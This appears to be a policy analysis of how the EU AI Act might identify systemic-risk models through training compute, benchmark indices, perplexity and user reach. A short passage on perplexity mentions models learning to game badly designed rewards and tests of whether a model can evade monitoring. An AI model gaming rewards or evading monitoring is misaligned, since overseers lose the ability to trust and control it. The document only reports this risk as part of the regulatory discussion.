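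Erben and colleagues consider detecting hidden training runs by making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters and look for undeclared ones with satellite images or energy data. These measures would need new laws or international agreements. Protecting whistleblowers is more realistic in the short term because the Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive. An employee who knows the real compute figure could expose a false one that comparing documents would miss because it is the same in all of them.

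Another method is to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This has become less reliable as developers have found better training methods, because a model trained with a better method looks the same as one whose compute was under-reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models have typically been too high. An official who trusted those estimates might have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting.

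### The case for lowering the line and the case for raising it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same ones, and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. A regulator who wanted the threshold to mark a fixed level of danger, such as real help with making a biological weapon, would have to lower it quickly. But a much lower threshold would also cover many old models trained with less efficient methods, so the rule would probably need a cut-off date as well.

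However, the Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If all developers used equally efficient methods, the models trained with the most compute would still be the best, and a threshold meant to find them should rise. But if some developers are much more efficient than others, a high threshold will miss some of the best models. The dispute over 10^26 depends largely on how much developers differ in efficiency.

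Erben and colleagues argue for a higher threshold mainly because the AI Office can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models. They want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced and think that 10^25 FLOP covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used nearly four times the threshold but scored below a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on the four-domain test of generality. Hardware has also made 10^25 FLOP easier to reach. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which the developer xAI already had in 2024, could perform that many operations in about three days at 40% utilisation.

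Forecasts of how many models will exceed a given compute threshold vary widely. The JRC study's projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Even the higher threshold would therefore eventually cover far more than 20 models if left unchanged. They expect a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

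A moving threshold would cover close to the number of models that Erben and colleagues want, but developers could not be sure where it would be when they finished training, and a large company could shift it by announcing a bigger training run. The study's summary therefore recommends reviewing the threshold every six months, roughly the time frontier compute takes to double, though the main text leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly efficiency is growing.

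The argument from the AI Office's limited capacity makes administrative sense, but it fits the Act poorly. The Act ties changes in the threshold to technical progress, and a staff shortage does not make a model less capable. It would be more consistent with the Act to classify every model that meets the definition and save thorough evaluations for those that cause the most concern.

### The dispute over 10^25

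Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the scientific panel, also supported a revision, together with a way for providers to rebut the classification. If the threshold rises, a company with a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP automatically escapes the extra duties, whereas a rebuttal requires it to show that its model is weaker than the compute suggests.

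The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law because it can itself change the number through a delegated act. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but according to Bertuzzi it had still not committed to an update in April. The July amendment left the threshold at 10^25.

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so it is hard to establish how many models are now above the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade website, reported a count of more than 30 in May 2026 and attributed it to Epoch AI. This is weak evidence, because the count is secondhand and the same article gives the annual growth in compute as 44-fold, roughly ten times the usual estimate. Kaplan's remark about overestimates is a reason to distrust more careful outside counts as well.

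CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American lawmakers have generally chosen higher thresholds. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations and, according to the National Law Review, requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. The law reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It applies the label to the developer as well as the model, so a single training run above 10^26 makes a company a "frontier developer". The EU's presumption applies model by model, which makes it more sensitive to a company that builds a strong model with less compute.

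### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites an Anthropic clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the low totals do not come from leaving out the later stages of training.

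There may be exceptions. A commenter on the same forum page thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore catch the company's strongest models, but it would miss others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

This is a serious problem for the advice to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a threshold of 10^26 would select the models trained with the most compute, and in 2026 the two groups clearly differ. Regular increases would have made the mismatch worse. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in mid-2025 and raised it in line with the growth in compute, the threshold would have been several times higher by the end of 2026.

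The study had already warned that gains in efficiency could outpace the growth in compute, and that developers might improve existing models cheaply through further training, though it saw no sign of such improvements at the time. Kaplan now credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures, which show large gains from reinforcement learning in models whose first stage of training had barely improved. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a filter based on it still has some use.

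Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold need not catch everything, because the Commission can still designate models below it. They give the same reply to the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that small models increasingly beat larger ones. But if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to find a large share of one leading developer's models itself and build a case for designating each of them.

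Keeping the threshold at 10^25 and making it easier to remove weak models from the class seems better for now. The provider of an old or mediocre model could submit benchmark results showing how far the model lags behind, and the AI Office could check those much faster than it could investigate every strong model between 10^25 and 10^26. Even this may not work for long. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using about 1.5 × 10^25 a year later, and 2.5 × 10^24, well below the present threshold, a year after that.

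## Combining benchmark scores into one measure of capability

If compute is a poor guide to which models are the most advanced, the obvious alternative is to measure what the models can do. A provider that contests its classification might send the AI Office a dozen benchmark results, some showing its model level with the best and others showing it well behind. To combine such results, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a capability index, a single number computed from a model's scores on several benchmarks. The authorities would pick a reference model, and any model with an index at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities.

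Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authorities. They also do not address whether the index is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

### Reducing several scores to one

Averaging, the simplest way to combine benchmark scores, works badly when benchmarks use different scales, or when models' scores vary a lot on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise correlated measurements.

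Suppose 30 models have each taken a mathematics test and a science test. On a chart with the mathematics score on one axis and the science score on the other, each model is a point. Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, so the points form a long, tilted cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line through this cloud along which the points are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component. The second component is a line at right angles to the first, and here it would show whether a model is better at mathematics than its science score suggests.

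To put all benchmarks on the same footing, the analyst first standardises each score:

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the model's score, m the average score of all models on that benchmark, and s the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The first component is then the weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ that varies most from model to model, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. With two benchmarks that have a positive correlation r, the weights are always equal and the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. If r is 0.8, one number captures 90% of the variance in two.

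Principal component analysis uses only the correlations between scores, so it gives the most weight to benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the others, whether or not they matter for systemic risk. A test of knowledge about pathogens might get a low weight because its scores correlate weakly with scores on school mathematics, even if a high score would indicate a dangerous capability.

This use of PCA on language models comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is a formula that predicts how models improve with more compute. Researchers usually derive one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the results of 77 existing models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of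 the variance in these results, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers interpret the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

Within each family, a model's score on the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

where S is the score, C the compute, and θ and ν are numbers that differ between families. An efficient developer can therefore reach a given score with much less compute than an inefficient one. This makes the score attractive to a regulator, since it measures the result of training and not the amount of computation behind it. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from the benchmark results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, so scores on simple tests do contain some information about harder work.

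But they wanted to make predictions, where small errors matter less than they do in a legal threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the 97% figure to support their proposal, but that figure requires three components and their index uses only the first.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest has six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, exam questions from many subjects, with ten answer options each;
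- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH level 5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming exercises;
- SWE-bench Verified, in which the model works as an agent to repair real software;
- MLE-bench, in which it works as an agent on machine-learning projects.

To save money, they would use only part of the last two benchmarks, including 50 of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a model solves about half of those 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so this part of the index would be imprecise.

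They recommend five criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted. More than 100 citations or regular use by developers might indicate this. It should measure general capabilities or a skill that the other benchmarks miss. It should not be saturated, meaning that the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. It should be public if providers have to test their own models. It should not require too much money or time, with $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's work as a rough limit.

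These criteria conflict. Citations take years to accumulate, so a well-cited benchmark is often one that models have nearly mastered. HumanEval had 5,561 citations in July 2025, against 516 for the MMLU-Pro paper. But Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the best models. Public questions also end up in training data. The study suggests that the authorities could keep hidden test sets or let providers run secret questions through an interface, but then providers could no longer check the whole test themselves.

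A multidisciplinary expert group could oversee the choice of benchmarks. The group would have a lot of influence, because a company whose models are strong at programming but weak at science would score higher or lower depending on which benchmarks were included.

### The formula and its trial

The study tries the method on 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks, so the resulting formula includes no test of agents:

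Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where P, G, M and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The illustrative reference model, GPT-4o, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The four products are 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The study gives 0.99 because it calculated with unrounded coefficients. A score of 0 corresponds to the average model in the table.

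After standardisation, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares of 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233 in the order of the formula. GPQA has a larger coefficient than HumanEval because models' scores vary less on it. The coefficients imply standard deviations of about 15 percentage points on GPQA and 24 on HumanEval.

Some of the results were:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index |
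|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
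| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.752 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.000 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −3.963 |

Nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't, although it is well above the Act's compute threshold.

The first component explains 69% of the variance in the trial, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would explain about 25%, so the scores have a lot in common. But 69% is less than Ruan and colleagues found, and the index discards the other 31%, including any consistent difference between models that are good at different things.

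Because the weights are nearly equal, PCA may add little to a plain average. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a plain average to correlate strongly with the index, and in their table both put the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. They also offer a simpler version, which rescales every benchmark to run from 0 to 1 and then takes a weighted average. The weights come either from PCA or from the authorities' own view of what matters. This version seems better for a legal test, because a provider could understand it and a court could check it. PCA would make more of a difference if some benchmarks were scored in percentages and others in different units.

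### Bad entries in the table

Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with "many known failures". DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The researchers also imputed a few missing scores, but the table doesn't mark which ones.

Both Llama 2 models have a GPQA score of 0.393, which is the average of the other 31 models' scores, so these two entries were probably filled in with that average. Other entries are hard to believe. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview, while the larger Llama 2 model scores 0%. On the same benchmark, the small Llama 3 8B scores 47.7% and Llama 3 70B scores 25.5%. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 1.5% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

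A bad entry, such as a failed run for Llama 2, misplaces that model and slightly changes every other model's score, because the averages, standard deviations and weights all come from the same table. Models that fail to answer on several benchmarks at once may also make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. An official version would need a clean table, as the study acknowledges, and someone would have to rerun suspicious tests before calculating anything.

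### Stable rankings and an unstable border

The study uses Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changes when the data change. Tau is based on the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.9129 means that the two rankings order 23 pairs differently.

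| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Random noise, 5 points | 0.913 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.818 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.978 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.813 |

(For the largest noise, the study prints both 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only the second corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.)

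Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". That seems fair for the ranking as a whole, but most pairs of models are easy to rank. No reasonable amount of noise would put Llama 2 ahead of o3-mini, for example. Classification depends on the few models near the threshold, and Kendall's tau across the whole table provides very little information about them.

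The study doesn't examine the border, but its table shows Mistral Large 0.051 below GPT-4o. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, so each right answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.0165, to the index. Mistral Large is therefore about three right answers on GPQA short of the border for high-impact capabilities. A score of 42% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, because a model could easily have scored higher or lower on a different set of equally hard questions.

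The study's noise test supports the same conclusion. The smallest amount of noise it tested, 2.5 points on each benchmark, changes a model's index with a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than twice the gap between the two models. If both models' scores contained that much noise, Mistral Large would rank higher nearly two times in five. Averaging three runs, as the study recommends for most of the question-and-answer benchmarks, reduces the noise from variation between runs but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the test.

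A hard line at 0.993 would treat nearly identical models differently for no good reason, so an official index should at least come with a margin of error. The standard error from GPQA alone is about 0.115 on the index, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.23 either way. Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini would all fall within that margin of the line. The AI Office could treat such models as undecided and look at other evidence.

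The choice of reference model matters even more. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o "arbitrarily" as of February 2025 and wrote that by July, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 models would qualify instead of nine. On the most literal reading of the Act, only o3-mini would qualify. The choice among these options cannot be settled statistically, because they reflect different views of how many models should bear the extra duties.

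### The three-step screen

Running all six benchmarks on every model would waste effort on weak ones, so the study proposes a screen. Its percentages are only illustrative.

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. Testing stops if the model scores below 40% and 45%, respectively.
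3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the index.

Applied to the trial's table, the first step would remove 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step is ambiguous. If a model must miss both marks to be removed, the step removes only Llama 3.1 70B and leaves 13 models. If missing one mark is enough, it also removes Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus, leaving 11. On either reading, the screen would save a lot of testing in this sample while keeping all nine models that score at or above GPT-4o.

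The screen could still miss a model with an uneven profile. Suppose a model trained heavily on reasoning scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA, 88% on MATH and 94% on HumanEval. Its index would be about 2.26, more than double the threshold, but the screen would release it at the first step. A provider that wanted to avoid classification would also only need to score a few points lower on one benchmark. A safer screen would release a model early only if it were far below the cutoff, or if the provider's other published results were just as weak.

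### How quickly the 2025 basket wore out

The study's set of benchmarks was already becoming outdated when it came out in October 2025. In the trial, o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports. According to Mentat, frontier models now score between 91% and 95% on GPQA-diamond, compared with about 65% for experts with doctorates in the field. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 94.6% on GPQA-diamond and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

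GPQA is still not saturated by the study's definition, since 95% is more than one point below 100%. But benchmarks contain mistakes, and a model that answers correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, according to Understanding AI. MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and then companies stopped reporting them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling for such reasons, which it would have to do in this case.

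The 2025 index can't rank today's best models because its benchmarks are saturated. A model with perfect scores would get an index of 4.90, and one with 95% on every benchmark would get 4.39. Raising a GPQA score from 91% to 95% adds only 0.13, about as much as the smallest noise in the robustness test. The index can still show that a model is far behind the best ones, since a model at GPT-4o's level would be more than three points lower. It therefore remains useful to a provider that wants an old model removed from the systemic-risk class.

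To address this problem, the study recommends an update every six months. The authorities would replace saturated benchmarks, move the threshold, and revise the instructions for running the tests. A model could then leave the class because other models had improved, even if it was unchanged and still in use. This fits the definition of high-impact capabilities, but it is an odd way to manage risk, since the model can still do everything it could before.

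Setting the new threshold is still difficult. It is supposed to lie between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest, so the authorities would already need to know which models are the most advanced. The index can rank models and may reveal a natural gap between two groups, but in the trial there is no obvious gap around GPT-4o. Making the basket binding through a delegated act would also be difficult, because the three-month objection period would use up half the life of each version. Non-binding guidelines would be quicker to change.

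Changing the set of benchmarks also changes the scale. If the authorities replaced HumanEval with a harder test and ran the PCA again, GPT-4o would no longer score 0.99, and a score of 1.5 on the new index would not be comparable to 1.5 on the old one. To compare models across the two, the authorities would have to run the new test on the models scored on the old index, including those that providers had since withdrawn.

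### Indices that survive a change of tests

Ho and colleagues designed their scale for exactly this situation. Whereas PCA needs a complete table, they estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The ability scores in the test of generality work similarly, but their difficulty levels come from rating the tasks in advance.

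The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the scores a complete table would contain. They set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

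This approach solves most of the update problem. Testing a few models on both a new benchmark and older ones is enough to link the new benchmark to the scale, so the old models don't have to be retested. The estimates for existing models still shift a little with new data, and a legal threshold would have to allow for that.

A single scale also makes it easier to choose a margin. The frontier has moved up by about 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. A regulator could decide, for example, that a model "matches" the most advanced if it is no more than a year behind. In the results that Ho and colleagues list, GPT-5 leads with 2.65, so the cut-off would be 2.10. The lightweight o1-mini would qualify with 2.16, and GPT-4.5 would miss by 0.01. A better scale makes the rule easier to explain, but there will always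 be a model that narrowly misses the cut-off.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an idea of the margin of error. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, is 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the legal threshold were 155, no one could say with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

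The scale describes each model with one number, and Ho and colleagues show where this fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale, because if every model scores near zero on a test, researchers can tell that it is hard but not how hard. The results also mix scores from Epoch AI's own tests with scores from other sources, where different evaluators gave models different tools.

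Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work and employs two of the five researchers. The code is public, which makes it easier to check for bias. If the AI Office adopted the method, it would still be wise to have someone without ties to the developers being ranked run it.

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself, much as the authorities could in the simplified version of the JRC index. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* describes version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, from October 2026. It has nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, programming, science and general ability. For the first time, 60% of the weight goes to private questions or hidden answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. In one programming test, FrontierCode 2.0, the score depends on whether the software's maintainers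 would accept the model's changes, as well as whether the program runs.

The gap between open and closed models was much wider on the new version. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had promised to release its parameters but had not yet done so, and the best open models already available for download scored 32. If a regulator had counted every model within 10 points of the leader as among the most advanced, the best open model would have lost that status because the questions changed.

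The version 5 scores also depend heavily on how long a model is allowed to think. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Rules that use a reference model therefore also need to specify its settings.

Artificial Analysis now publishes both a current index and a stable one, since they have different uses. Its Progress Index, modelled on Epoch AI's, puts the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale. The AI Office would similarly need hard, partly secret tests to find the best current models, and a linked scale to show how far behind them an older model is.

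### Perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that needs no exam questions at all. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing models by how well they predict text. After pre-training, the model reads text that was not in its training data and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The measure is

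log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. Lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power, and researchers also call the logarithm the "loss".

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. From 0.99 to 0.76, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. That increase seems small compared with the difference in ability between a fluent chatbot and a research mathematician. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value, but expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

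Pachocki's proposal calls on developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed it a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want other evaluations alongside it. The proposal isn't about classification under the AI Act, but perplexity would interest anyone looking for a capability threshold, because it doesn't saturate the way exams do and follows a model's pre-training directly.

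Log-perplexity can also show changes that compute figures don't. OpenAI published values for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute. These figures warrant caution because the test set is small and comes from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

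The main problem is that perplexity ignores everything that happens after pre-training. Anthropic's Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, and OpenAI's figures support the objection. IT之家 reports how Kaplan compared them with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
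| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(These index values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, because most of the benchmarks behind them are Anthropic's own, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.)

The first three models have almost the same perplexity, but reinforcement learning raised o3's score 22 points above GPT-4o's. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

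Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it becomes a target. A limit only on pre-training might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize points or pursue goals its developer didn't intend. Kaplan's suggested alternatives include indices like Epoch AI's that measure finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

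OpenAI had already admitted several weaknesses, including the omission of later training. It had also admitted that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows its lowest possible value, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that value, a small fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability, so equal falls would not be equally important.

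The AI Office's most immediate obstacle is comparing models from different companies. Developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. An official test could avoid this by using the Commission's own secret texts and measuring the loss per character instead of per token. Developers would then have to give the AI Office access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which most of them never release, and the result would still describe a different model from the one on the market. The AI Office could use a perplexity test to help explain why a new model is unexpectedly strong, or to learn months before release that one is coming, but o3 shows why it shouldn't use the test to decide which models belong in the class.

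## Counting a model's users

Training compute and benchmark scores identify the strongest models, so both would miss an older, weaker model in a chatbot that half of Europe used. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators could also consider reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. The paper is another of the six JRC studies, and two of its four authors, Hovy and Vanschoren, also worked on the capability index.

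### How an ordinary model could do harm

Chatbots' answers to questions about elections, diets and history leave out some facts and frame others in a certain way. A slight slant hardly matters in one answer, but a popular model repeats it in millions of conversations, so the errors don't cancel out as they might if people consulted many sources with different slants. Röttger and colleagues give several examples, including a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that reinforces gender stereotypes in creative writing, and one that misinforms people about climate change.

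Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases. The researchers concede that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, so they expect less severe harm than from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But they think the harm is "almost certainly" happening already, because it comes from normal use. They leave out effects of AI in general, such as job losses, and the dangers of using a model in a hospital or a power grid, which depend on where people use it rather than how many people use it.

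### Whether chatbots change people's minds

The JRC study cites no experiments on users' opinions, but several large ones appeared in 2025 and 2026. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

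Even Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 6 points. When a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more training compute adds only 1.6 points. This supports the argument that a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to influence people.

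In December 2025, *Nature* published similar experiments by Lin and others around elections. In the United States, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it moved people by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, while PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* puts the shift at nearly four. Among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points, according to Particle.news' *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots made less reliable factual claims when arguing for right-wing positions.

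It is less clear that chatbots persuade people better than older methods do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos on three policies and found practically no difference. But according to Scientific American, Rand considers the shift in the American election experiment substantially bigger than one would expect from traditional campaign ads.

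All these chatbots had instructions to persuade, and the participants in Lin's experiments knew it (Nature Asia, 2025). The JRC study is about models that influence people without anyone intending it. The closest test of this is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), in which people read AI-written accounts of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. The accounts changed readers' opinions even when the information was accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts.

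AI may shift people's views even when they don't ask it a question. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues with an autocomplete tool that researchers had deliberately biased. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved toward the tool's position by roughly 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, an eighth of its range, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions. Warnings about possible bias made little difference.

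A warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. People first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. Perhaps people discount a source they see as a political opponent but ignore a general disclaimer. If so, a model with a reputation for neutrality could have more influence than an openly partisan one.

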